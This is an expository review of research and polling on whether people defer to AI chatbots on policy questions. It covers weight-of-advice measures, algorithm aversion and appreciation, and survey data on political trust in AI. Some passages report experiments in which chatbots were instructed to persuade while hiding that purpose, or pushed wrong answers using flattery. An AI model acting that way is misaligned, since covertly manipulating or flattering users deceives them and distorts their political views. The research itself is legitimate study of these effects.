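# Will the public defer to AI on contested policy questions?

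## What does it mean to defer to an AI on a policy question?

A person defers to an AI on a policy question when they adopt a political view at least partly because the AI gave it, and not only because its reasons convinced them. Psychologists have long studied how people use advice, and political scientists have long studied how messages change opinions. Philosophers have argued over whether people should take someone else's word on moral questions. Chatbots have brought these lines of work together, because people now ask them about taxes, elections and immigration and get fluent answers, often with a recommendation.

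The chatbots run on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a program that learns from a very large amount of text and then writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers train it further so that it usually gives helpful answers. Each answer depends on all this training, the wording of the question and the earlier conversation. It often also depends on hidden instructions that the company running the service adds before the user's message. A chatbot that recommends a higher minimum wage to one user may therefore give another user a different answer. Users can defer to an LLM's answer, treating it as a view with some authority, whether or not the LLM believes anything.

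### Deference, reasons, reliance and trust

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, says that a person defers when their belief rests on the fact that someone else holds it. If advice prompts a belief that the person's own reasons then support, Howell does not count it as deference. Suppose two voters ask a chatbot about rent control, and it argues against it. One voter follows the argument, compares it with what she knows of her own city, and agrees. The other also agrees, but remembers only which side the chatbot took. Learning later that the chatbot was faulty would remove his basis for the belief but little of hers.

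She has probably still taken something on trust, though, because the argument is likely to have included a claim she had no means of checking, say about how many flats landlords took off the market. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) treats such cases as partial deference, in which the source's word is one reason among several. Some philosophers reserve "deference" for cases where the source's word overrides everything else a person has to go on. The weaker usage suits politics better, because few people come to a question about rent with no views of their own, and an all-or-nothing definition would leave hardly any deference to study.

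Persuasion is a broader term than deference. It covers any change of view that a message or conversation causes, whether through deference or through reasons, so a finding that chatbots persuade people does not show how they do it.

Reliance means acting or answering in line with advice. A voter with no time to read up on a ballot measure may mark the box a chatbot suggested and still have no opinion on the measure. Howell calls this active deference and distinguishes it from doxastic deference, in which the person comes to believe what the adviser believes, though the vote counts the same in either case.

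Stated trust, meaning what people tell researchers about a source, is a poor guide to other forms of deference. In the experiment behind *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated LLM advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones. Yet they gave about the same to charity whether they had talked to an LLM, a person or nobody. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave away the full £97 in all 20 tries, so its advice could have pushed participants to give more if it voiced that preference. Lower trust can also leave people's views unchanged. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 people a news article about a proposed policy. An AI label made readers think the article was less accurate but did not change their support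 for the policy.

### Deferring on facts, on values or on the verdict

A contested policy question is one on which informed people disagree partly because they weigh values differently. For example, whether to raise the minimum wage depends on how many jobs the increase would eliminate, which is a disputed question of fact. It also depends on how much a lost job matters compared with a better-paid one, which no labour-market study can settle.

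Some invented figures make the structure plain. Say that a rise would lift the pay of 1,000,000 workers and cost J jobs, and that a citizen regards one lost job as being as bad as w pay rises are good. She should support the rise if 1,000,000 is greater than w × J. She starts out believing that J is 100,000 and sets w at 15. The losses then weigh 1,500,000 and she is against. Now she asks a chatbot, and there are several ways for her to end up in favour:

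- She accepts its estimate that only 50,000 jobs would go. The losses now weigh 750,000, and her values have not moved.
- She accepts its judgement that a lost job is only five times as bad as a pay rise is good. The losses weigh 500,000, and her estimate of the facts has not moved.
- She asks whether to support the rise, reads "yes", and takes the verdict without touching either number.

Howell's types of moral deference fit these cases fairly well. Adopting the job estimate is empirical deference, which Howell ordinarily finds unproblematic. Adopting the weighting is foundational deference, because the citizen acquires a value she did not have and could not have derived from her existing values. Philosophers' objections to moral deference apply most strongly to this type.

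Deferring to an AI's verdict is harder to classify. Howell describes a priest who works out what a parishioner's own values imply, and calls this derivative deference because the answer still rests on the parishioner's values. A chatbot could do the same for a citizen who told it that w was 15. But a one-line question doesn't include w, so the chatbot's "yes" reflects some estimate and some weighting. If the weighting is not hers, she has accepted a value judgement without noticing. Most seemingly harmless help with a complicated policy could contain such a judgement, and users would find it hard to tell.

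### The judge-advisor experiment

Psychologists have a standard way of measuring how far advice moves people. In a judge-advisor experiment the participant, or judge, gives a first answer as a number, sees an adviser's number, and then gives a final answer. The researcher computes the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from an initial opinion toward the advice. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, someone who goes halfway scores 0.5, and someone who adopts it outright scores 1. If a citizen puts her support for a carbon tax at 40 out of 100, a chatbot advises 80, and she moves to 50, she has gone a quarter of the way, so her weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.25.

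Researchers have mostly used the method on quantities with a right answer, such as the distance between two cities, but it also works on opinions. In *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates*, participants rated from 0 to 100 how trustworthy faces looked, saw a number without being told its source, and then revised their rating.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved, on average, 39% of the way from their own first answer towards the advice. An even average of two independent estimates would usually be more accurate. When people had no useful information about the adviser, they moved 35% of the way on objective questions and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones. The higher figure may not mean that people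 are especially open to advice on policy, because the subjective group includes stock forecasts and ratings of service providers. Being unsure about a share price is different from caring more about jobs than about pay.

An average weight can also mislead, because different patterns of deference can produce the same average. As Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) explain in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, a judge who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30% has a mean weight of 0.3 without ever compromising. Similarly, if everyone in a population starts at 40 on the carbon tax and the chatbot advises 80, a mean weight of 0.25 could result from everyone moving to 50, or from a quarter moving to 80 while the rest stay at 40.

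### Before-and-after agreement scales

Researchers on political persuasion seldom use the weight of advice. In the usual design, as Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants rate their agreement with a statement, talk to an LLM instructed to change their minds, and then rate their agreement again. The researchers measure the change, usually in percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100, so the citizen who went from 40 to 50 on the carbon tax counts as a shift of 10 points.

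The two measures cannot be converted into each other. Had the chatbot advised 60, the same 10-point shift would have been a weight of 0.5. A persuasive message usually argues for a side without naming a number, so the weight has no denominator. If an analyst assumes that the message "advises" 100, the weight falls to 10/60, or about 0.17, solely because of that assumption. The agreement scale has one clear advantage on divisive subjects: it records people who move away from the message. Judge-advisor researchers typically score such moves as zero, and Bailey and colleagues point out that this biases the average towards finding that people take advice.

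Neither measure shows deference by itself. The citizen's 10 points could come from an argument she found good, from the thought that the chatbot probably knows, or from neither. *On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) reports four experiments in which judges were told that the advice was useless. Their estimates still shifted towards it, even after the analysis accounted for any deliberate use of the advice. The paper attributes this to anchoring, the tendency of later estimates to move towards a number someone has already seen. A judge-advisor task that gives only a number therefore rules out persuasion by argument but not anchoring.

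### Two tests for deference

To detect deference, a researcher has to vary one part of the advice, such as its source, and keep the rest the same. If the same words move people more when they come from a more authoritative source, the difference is due to the source. Bailey and colleagues' pooled figures show this pattern, with judges moving 48% of the way towards advisers whose description suggested high quality, 37% towards neutral ones and 32% towards poor ones. These are comparisons across many studies, but they make it hard to believe that the source has no effect.

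*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether crediting a policy message to an AI changes how much it persuades people. The researchers gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies on which opinion is not very polarised, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They credited the message to an expert AI model, a human policy expert or no one. Views moved by 9.74 points on average. The AI label made a difference of about one point compared with the human label and a tenth of a point compared with no label, and neither difference was statistically significant.

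The experiment counts against any large extra deference, or extra resistance, to AI as such. It does not show that readers weighed the reasons instead of deferring, because readers who deferred equally to an AI expert and a human one would produce the same numbers. Comparing them with the group that saw no label does not resolve this, since 39% of that group assumed a human author and 31% an AI.

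Adding an AI label can also fail to change what people know about the source. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent one, but 98 to 99% of people in every group knew that they were talking to an AI. When the researchers also disclosed the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its persuasive purpose, support rose by only 6.3 points. So knowledge about the source can matter a good deal. It is less certain that the smaller rise reflects less deference, because people who saw the instructions also reported arguing back more in their heads, and they may simply have examined the chatbot's reasons more critically.

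The other test removes the reasons and holds the recommendation fixed. If "support the tax" on its own moves people as far as "support the tax" with three good arguments, the arguments are not what persuaded them. Jones and colleagues ran a similar comparison with 420 psychology students, using science and reasoning questions with right answers. Each student faced an AI that pushed the wrong answer to a question the student had answered correctly and with great confidence. After a conversation, 42% adopted the AI's answer, compared with 17% after a one-line hint with no argument. The added effect of conversation may not have come from reasons, however, since flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. Landes and colleagues ran both tests on moral dilemmas. Also studying moral dilemmas, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2026) found in *Justification optional* that people accepted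 advice with reasons no more readily than advice without.

The tests work best together. Suppose an AI's full case for the carbon tax moves people 10 points, and the same case moves them 7 when it comes from a source they have no reason to respect. Suppose also that the AI's recommendation of 80, given without reasons, moves them 4 points, and an 80 they know to be worthless moves them 1 point through anchoring. The source then accounts for about 3 points in both comparisons. Real results need not match this closely. Landes and colleagues point out that people may defer to advice because it looks well argued, without judging the arguments themselves. In that case, people are treating the reasons as a sign of quality, and an experiment that varies only the name on the message will miss this kind of deference.

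People can defer to an AI on whether to support a policy, or on the factual estimates and values behind that verdict. Gallegos and colleagues measured support for a policy, as did Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. To learn whether a chatbot had changed someone's estimate of the job losses or her view of how much a job is worth, a researcher would have to ask her about both before and after she used it.

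## Do people prefer advice from algorithms or from other people?

Psychologists were comparing human judgement with mechanical rules long before chatbots existed. They use "algorithm" for any set procedure that turns information into an estimate, from a short formula to a trained AI model. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, trace the comparison back to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies and found that formulas predicted outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations better than people did. A later analysis of 136 studies found that algorithms outperformed people by 10% on average. The experts whom the formulas had beaten were sceptical, and researchers came to assume that people in general distrust algorithms. The two best-known experimental studies of this assumption seemed to have opposite results.

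### Losing faith in an algorithm after seeing it err

Algorithm aversion means preferring human advice or judgement to an algorithm's, even where the algorithm does as well or better. Dietvorst and colleagues studied it in five experiments with 2,367 participants. In the first, participants played admissions officers at a business school. They saw details of real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how each had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same details.

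Some participants first practised on 15 applicants and saw how far off their own forecasts were. Others saw the model's errors, others saw both, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more applicants. The bonus was a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the correct value.

Every group would have done better by choosing the model. People's forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's in the admissions task, and 90–97% more in a task that involved ranking US states by their number of airline passengers. Yet in all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Of the people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. Even they chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, although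 in one of the airline experiments that difference could have been due to chance.

People seemed less forgiving of the model's errors than of their own. In the admissions experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 after practice, but this difference is not statistically reliable.

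Inflated expectations of the model can explain only part of this. The control group in the larger airline experiment guessed that the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6. They also overestimated themselves, guessing that they would get 17 right, when participants got 2. Participants also rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this could expect a person to stop making an error but a model to keep repeating it.

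### The same advice under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, studied people who had no track record to go on. In their judge-advisor experiments, everyone got the same number as advice, but some read that an algorithm had produced it and others that people had. Algorithm appreciation means giving the same advice more weight when it appears to come from an algorithm than from a person, and it turned up in each task:

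- When 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, they moved 45% of the way towards the algorithm's number and 30% of the way towards the human one.
- When 215 people forecast how high songs would place in the charts, the figures were 37% and 21%.
- When 286 people predicted how much a stranger would like a potential date, the figures were 38% and 26%.

The researchers also asked 119 academics to predict the dating result, and on average they expected people to prefer the human advice.

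In one experiment, participants estimated how likely Britain was to trigger Article 50, the legal step for leaving the European Union, before July 2017. They also estimated how likely a North American or EU government was to impose sanctions over a cyberattack. Across these and two non-political questions, 301 members of the public gave advice more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm rather than other people. A group of 70 US national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, and they were less accurate than the public when the advice came from an algorithm. These were all forecasts that could be checked against events, so the results may not apply to questions about what should happen, such as whether Britain should leave the EU.

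People also fell well short of fully deferring to algorithms. In a further experiment with 671 people, some learned that the advice came from an algorithm combining 314 people's estimates, and others that it came from one person randomly chosen from the 314. The first group moved their own estimates 34% of the way toward the advice, and the second group moved theirs 24%. Logg and colleagues calculate that the algorithm group should have moved the whole way, since an average of 314 guesses is far more reliable than a single one.

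### Why the two results are compatible

Dietvorst's participants turned against the model after seeing it make mistakes, whereas Logg's never saw the algorithm's results. Before any feedback, both groups favored the algorithm. Dietvorst's control group had more confidence in the model than in themselves. When Logg and colleagues reran the airline task without a practice round, 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant. Many later writers cited Dietvorst's 2015 experiments as proof that people generally dislike algorithms, but the experiments had not shown this.

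The experiments also made different comparisons. Dietvorst's participants mostly chose between the model and their own judgement, which people tend to overrate. In Logg's rerun, the share choosing the algorithm fell from 88% to 66% when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. This doesn't fully explain the results, because in Dietvorst's last experiment people chose between the model and a stranger, and they were still less likely to choose the model after seeing it perform.

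The measures also differ. An all-or-nothing choice records only which source someone ranks first, while the weight of advice records how far someone moves towards the advice. A person could refuse to let an algorithm make her forecast and still move 40% of the way towards the algorithm's number.

A citizen who asks a chatbot about rent control is usually closer to Logg's participants than to Dietvorst's, because she may never learn whether its forecast of rents was right, and no later event can show that it weighed tenants' interests against landlords' correctly. She may still notice a factual mistake, and people's reactions to chatbot errors help explain when they rely on AI more or less.

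### Subjective tasks and the wish for personal treatment

In these experiments people made forecasts that could be checked. In *Let the Machine Decide*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) found that people trust algorithms less on tasks that seem to depend on opinion or intuition. They ran online advertisements for financial and dating advice from either a human or an algorithm. For financial advice, 1.8% of viewers clicked on the human version and 1.6% on the algorithm version. For dating advice, the rates were 2.1% and 0.5%.

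How subjective a task seems can depend on how it is described. In another experiment, Castelo and colleagues asked people to use an algorithm to predict a stock index. They told some that prices follow numerical indicators and others that prices follow feelings and intuition. Reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 under the numerical description and 0.22 under the emotional one. The difference almost vanished when participants first read about algorithms making art and recognising emotions. According to Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, people also clicked more on an advertisement for algorithmic dating advice when it claimed that objective data was the best way to choose a partner.

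Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge found across nine studies that people were less willing to use healthcare from an AI than from a human, as NYU's *Patients trust doctors over medical AI* (2019) reports. They traced this mainly to "uniqueness neglect", the concern that an AI is less able than a person to account for someone's particular characteristics and circumstances. The resistance disappeared when participants were promised that the AI's care would be personalised, when they were considering care for someone else, or when the AI only supported a doctor's decision.

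Critics reanalysed the data and found that people clearly preferred the AI when they knew it outperformed the human provider. In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, Longoni and Bonezzi (2020) replied that they had never claimed that patients always reject AI. They argued that people weigh their dislike of AI against other considerations, such as cost and performance.

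Uniqueness neglect may also explain why Logg's participants accepted an algorithm's advice about dating while Castelo's avoided it. Logg's participants were predicting a stranger's reaction, whereas Castelo's saw advertisements offering help with their own love lives. The American Marketing Association's *When consumers prefer human advice over AI and what policymakers should know* reports a similar pattern. People deciding for themselves generally preferred human advice, but bystanders showed no significant preference. The preference for human advice also weakened when a decision had little personal relevance.

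### When AI seems capable and the task impersonal

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined these ideas in the capability–personalisation framework. It holds that people prefer AI to humans when the AI seems more capable than people at the task and the task does not seem to need personal treatment. Otherwise, they prefer humans. Qin and colleagues tested this on 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They use "appreciation" for any preference for AI over humans, including in ratings and choices, which is broader than the extra weight that Logg measured.

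Meta-analysts often combine results measured on different scales by using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). In Logg's weight-guessing task, the averages were 0.45 and 0.30 and the standard deviation was about 0.36, so d was 0.15 / 0.36, or about 0.42. In both of the 2025 meta-analyses described here, a positive d means that people preferred AI to humans.

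Qin and colleagues found appreciation where both conditions held, with an average d of 0.27, and aversion elsewhere, with an average d of −0.50. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen score for an AI would be higher than one for a human about 58% of the time in the first case, and the human's score would be higher about 64% of the time in the second. Both effects are real on average, but neither is large enough to predict what a particular person will do.

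The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* breaks the results down further. The breakdown here excludes eight outliers. The prediction interval should contain the true effect in about four out of five new settings of the same kind.

| AI seems more capable? | Personal treatment seems needed? | Results pooled | Average d | 80% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 106 | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
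| Yes | Yes | 27 | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | 181 | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | 92 | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

Predicting a product's sales belongs in the top row, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*. Recommending films and diagnosing skin cancer belong in the second row because people want personal treatment there, even though AI performs well. The second row has only 27 results, but they are the most consistent of the four rows. If people come to see AI as highly capable but still think of their values as their own, this row also matters most for politics.

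The way the researchers sorted the studies weakens the test. Coders, not the original participants, rated how capable AI seemed in each of 93 decision contexts and how much the context called for personalisation. Each context therefore got one rating on each measure, even if the people in it saw the task differently. MIT Sloan gives the example of recruiters, who may see sorting CVs as impersonal, while applicants see it as very personal.

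The pooled results are also evidence against the simpler explanation that people reject AI on any subjective or emotional matter. When Qin and colleagues replaced their two ratings with ratings of how analytical or emotional each context was, the new ratings did not significantly predict appreciation. In emotional contexts where AI seemed capable, the average d was 0.18, which was not significantly different from zero. Responses to Castelo's advertisements may reflect a wish for personal treatment more than a dislike of algorithms in emotional matters.

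Appreciation was also stronger for physical robots than for algorithms, in countries with low unemployment, and when each participant judged only an AI or only a human instead of comparing the two. Aversion was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use. Researchers found stronger appreciation when they measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour, so people who say they would welcome AI advice may rely on it less than their answers suggest.

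### A small average aversion that has shrunk over time

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found a modest overall preference for humans (d = −0.21). This is compatible with Qin's larger numbers, because the average of the four rows in the table above, weighted by the number of results in each, is also roughly −0.2. Such an average depends heavily on which tasks researchers happened to study. The 95% prediction interval runs from −1.20 to 0.78 (*Descriptive Statistics*, the published output of Zehnle's analysis), so some settings produce strong aversion to algorithms and others strong appreciation.

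Aversion to AI has shrunk. The average effect size (d, where negative values favour humans) was −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. In the recent studies, people judged the competence and performance of AI and humans about equally (0.02), but their feelings (−0.17) and behaviour (−0.19) still favoured humans. People may now rate an AI as highly as a person but still be slightly more likely to choose the person.

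The trend could partly reflect a change in what researchers studied, since later experiments did not just repeat earlier ones. The data also end in 2023, soon after chatbots became widely used.

Aversion also depended on whether the human alternative was an expert. Zehnle and colleagues found an aversion to AI when studies compared it with a human expert (d = −0.27), but almost no difference when they compared it with a non-expert (d = 0.01). This helps explain Logg's results, because the advice labeled as human in those experiments was mostly attributed to ordinary participants. Someone who prefers a chatbot's explanation of inflation to a relative's might still prefer an economist's.

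The two meta-analyses have conflicting results on robots. Zehnle and colleagues found by far the strongest aversion to them (−0.83), while Qin found that they increased appreciation. The conflict matters little for political advice, because only 13 of Zehnle's 440 results concern robots and a chatbot has no body.

### What the framework implies for policy questions

For the citizen deciding whether to support a higher minimum wage, the estimate of job losses resembles a sales forecast because it does not depend on who asks. She may well believe that an AI can summarise labour-market research better than the people she knows. If she does, the framework implies algorithm appreciation.

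Her view of how bad it is to lose a job comes from her own values. If she wants advice on that question to fit her in particular, the framework implies that she will be averse to the AI's advice, however capable she thinks it is. She may also doubt that a machine can weigh jobs against pay well at all, which would also imply aversion.

If she only asks whether to support the rise, the prediction depends on how she sees the question. The top row of the table applies if she regards the minimum wage as a technical matter for economists, and one of the other rows applies if she regards it as a matter of fairness. Castelo's experiments suggest that wording could change which way people see it. People might rely more on a chatbot that presents its advice as a reading of the data than on one that presents the same advice as a weighing of values.

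Impartiality also complicates the prediction. Some citizens may prefer a chatbot to a politician because they think it has no party. In the framework, this could count as greater capability, since these citizens partly want a fair summary of both sides. Others may suspect that the developer has given the chatbot a political slant, in which case its apparent skill would not reassure them. Qin's two ratings do not distinguish competence from impartiality, because few of the pooled tasks involved opposing sides.

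Personalisation can also mean several things in politics. A café owner may want advice that takes account of her business, which a chatbot can give if she describes it. She may want advice that follows from her values, which it can try to give if she states them. Or she may want advice from someone on her side, which telling the chatbot more about herself would not provide. Longoni's patients stopped resisting the AI when its care seemed tailored to them. If the same holds in politics, a long conversation about the café owner's situation could turn aversion into appreciation. The pooled studies cannot test this, because very few of them involved a conversation.

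Other findings suggest that aversion to political advice from AI might be mild. The preference for human advice weakens when personal relevance is low, and many policies have little direct effect on the person considering them. A chatbot also leaves the vote to the citizen, and Zehnle and colleagues found less aversion to AI with limited autonomy (d = −0.05, indistinguishable from zero) than to AI with extensive autonomy (d = −0.28). *From Tools to Agents*, another meta-analysis, by Li, Lai and Wang, covers 287 results and over 119,000 people and draws a similar distinction between AI as a tool and AI as an agent that can decide for itself. However, Zehnle's estimates were more negative in areas close to government, at −0.45 for legal matters and public safety and −0.40 for social welfare.

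### How little of the evidence concerns politics

Qin's supplement lists more than 80 articles, none from after 2022. Judging by their titles, one concerns government decisions, one policing and five machine-written news, while many of the rest deal with hiring, medicine, driving or customer service. One is about voice assistants. None appears to be about policy opinions or LLM chatbots. A few concern machines that make moral decisions, which is closer to the question of whether people accept moral advice from AI. Zehnle's data are similar. Of the 440 results, 28 concern legal matters and public safety and 15 concern social welfare, and there is no category for political opinion.

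Newer experiments with LLMs have mostly concerned health. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 2,280 people read identical medical advice credited to an AI, a doctor or a doctor working with an AI, and rated it less reliable and less empathetic when AI was credited. Without labels, the preference can reverse. *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an experiment in which people could not tell an LLM's answers from doctors' answers and preferred the LLM's. *People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people found health advice from nurses more credible than advice from AI, but that the content often mattered more than the source.

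A chatbot user knows that the source is an AI and reads the whole answer, so the label and the quality of the writing may have opposite effects on the user's trust. The label seems to matter less in policy than in medicine, since it made almost no difference in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues. People may care more about the source when the advice is about their own health.

Economic questions are a closer comparison with policy. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, distinguishes people who avoid algorithms because they think them less able from people who dislike choosing an algorithm regardless of its ability. Participants judged answers to objective and subjective economic questions, and the information they received about whether a human or an algorithm had written each answer varied. They did not systematically favour the human answers.

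## How far do people say they trust AI on politics, and would they let it decide?

Few of the experiments on algorithm aversion and appreciation concerned politics, but pollsters have asked people whether they consult chatbots about politics and whether they believe the answers. Some have also asked whether people would let an AI make public decisions. That is a separate question, since a tenant could trust a chatbot's summary of a housing bill and still object to an AI deciding whether the bill becomes law.

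### How many people ask chatbots about politics

About a quarter of Americans use chatbots every day, according to the Pew Research Center (2026), a US polling organisation. Pew surveyed 5,273 adults in mid-October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. In *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, Van Green (2026) reports that about half of adults used chatbots, but only 8% were using them to find information about the elections.

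Most U.S. adults who used AI chatbots for election information wanted facts. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 76% of these users looked up candidates' positions and 71% checked claims they had come across elsewhere. But 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for, which is closer to asking the chatbot to decide. That 40% is about 3% of all adults, a rough estimate because only 427 people in the survey used chatbots for election information.

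The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked a broader question two years earlier. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 adults in the four days after the July 2024 general election. Of the 1,024 who used chatbots, 32% had asked one about current affairs or political issues in the previous four weeks, or 13% of everyone surveyed.

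The 13% is best read as an upper limit on how many people used a chatbot to help them vote, because the question covered any political topic. When the researchers asked people to pick their sources of political information over the same four weeks, only 9% chose chatbots, compared with 54% for television and 36% for social media. Some people who put political questions to a chatbot apparently do not consider it a source of political information. The British 13% and the American 8% come from different questions, so they do not show a decline.

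Use of AI for news seems to be growing slowly. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% worldwide between 2025 and 2026, but only 1% of people call AI their main source of news, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Press Gazette (2026) reports that weekly use is not rising in the UK or the US.

People also read AI answers they did not ask for. In a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered US voters (Caucus AI, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 2026), 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, while 62% expected to use Google Search, which often puts an AI-written summary above its results. Undecided voters were less likely than others to plan on using a chatbot (9%), but they were also less likely to plan on using any other source.

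### What people learn from a chatbot compared with a web search

Luettgau's team also tested whether chatbots leave people better or worse informed than a search engine does. They had 1,147 UK residents each research two of four subjects: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. Some used a search engine and others used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral). Before and after, participants rated their agreement with true and false statements about all four subjects. The two subjects each person did not research showed how much answers would have changed anyway.

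Research strengthened belief in the true statements and weakened belief in the false ones, by almost the same amount whether people used a chatbot or search. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, research widened the gap in belief between true and false statements by 0.26, and the chatbot group gained 0.02 more than the search group, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. That interval is too wide to establish Luettgau and colleagues' conclusion that people learn to the same extent either way, since it includes a chatbot advantage half as large as the average benefit of doing research and a disadvantage about a third as large. The chatbot users finished sooner, in about 18 minutes on average compared with 20.

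After researching a subject, people also agreed more with progressive statements about it and less with conservative ones. The shift was about the same with a chatbot as with a search engine, so it doesn't seem to be specific to chatbots.

In a further experiment with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction changed beliefs more than the ordinary chatbot did. This is hard to reconcile with the large rise in support that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured. The results may differ because Luettgau's participants were looking up facts across whole subjects, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's discussed one proposal with a chatbot that argued for it.

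The trial is somewhat reassuring about deference on facts. But its chatbots were 2024 models, most of which could not search the web, while newer ones usually can. It also did not measure whether people adopted a chatbot's verdict on a policy.

### Stated trust by source and topic

Enock and Margetts (2026) give the most detailed recent figures on trust in *Large Language Models in the UK*. In December 2025 they asked 2,002 UK adults how much they trusted LLMs and five other sources to give accurate information. Each person answered for two of six topics, so about 670 people answered for each topic.

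| Topic | Trust information from LLMs at least somewhat | Trust it very much |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | 70.8% | 23.5% |
| Climate change | 69.8% | 24.4% |
| Legal matters | 69.0% | 18.7% |
| Health issues | 66.9% | 18.0% |
| Elections | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Personal relationships | 37.6% | 9.7% |

On every topic, people trusted LLMs more than newspapers, television and social media, but less than experts and online search. They also trusted friends and family more than LLMs, except on climate change.

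These levels are probably higher than in the population as a whole. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a website where people take paid surveys, and 92.7% of their sample had used an LLM, compared with 58% nationally in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC that they cite. This difference matters because the odds of trusting LLMs were 3.3 to 4.5 times as high among people who used them at least weekly as among everyone else.

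The Reuters Institute found the same divide but much lower trust overall. Across the countries it surveyed, 20% of people trusted news from chatbots, but the figure was 44% among users and 17% among non-users. If nine in ten people in a sample were users, the same rates would put overall trust at about 41%, so the share of users in a survey can double the overall figure. It is also unclear whether using chatbots leads people to trust them or people who already trust them are more likely to start using them.

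"Information about elections" is also a vague phrase, covering both a polling station's opening hours and the likely effects of a party's tax plan. Someone might trust a chatbot on only one of these. The Caucus AI poll's narrower question was whether AI tools or the candidates themselves gave more accurate information about candidates. Only 14% chose AI, 36% chose the candidates, and another 36% thought neither was accurate.

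In Luettgau's survey, 87% of people who had used chatbots for politics found the answers accurate, and 62% thought the chatbot politically neutral. They split about evenly on whether it had influenced their perspective, and 60% said it had made no difference to how likely they were to vote. People can be wrong about what has influenced them, and experiments on moral advice show that how much people say they trust advice can differ greatly from how much it influences them.

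### AI compared with ordinary people and politicians

Trusting AI to be accurate is different from rating its judgement above people's. In July 2026, the polling company YouGov asked 1,110 US adult citizens whether AI was better or worse than people at three kinds of question. For questions that require factual knowledge, 44% said AI was better and 18% said it was worse. For complex reasoning, 33% said it was better and 28% said it was worse, and for creativity, 25% said better and 37% said worse.

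YouGov did not ask about moral or political judgement, and people who trust AI's knowledge of labour markets may not trust it to weigh lost jobs against higher pay. The narrow lead on complex reasoning is another reason not to assume that people who trust an AI's knowledge also trust its conclusions.

Respondents rated AI a better thinker than Donald Trump by 52% to 19% and than Joe Biden by 51% to 17%, but better than the average person by only 33% to 29%. Partisanship explains much of this gap. Democrats were far more likely to rate AI above Republicans than above Democrats, and Republicans did the reverse. People who call AI wiser than politicians may mostly be expressing a low opinion of the politicians they oppose.

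### Wanting advice but keeping the decision

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, has asked more directly about political authority in its Global Dialogues, online surveys of about a thousand people at a time across some 70 countries. Participants also read and vote on one another's views. The project's *How the World Lives with AI* sums up the 2025 rounds with the claim that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives.

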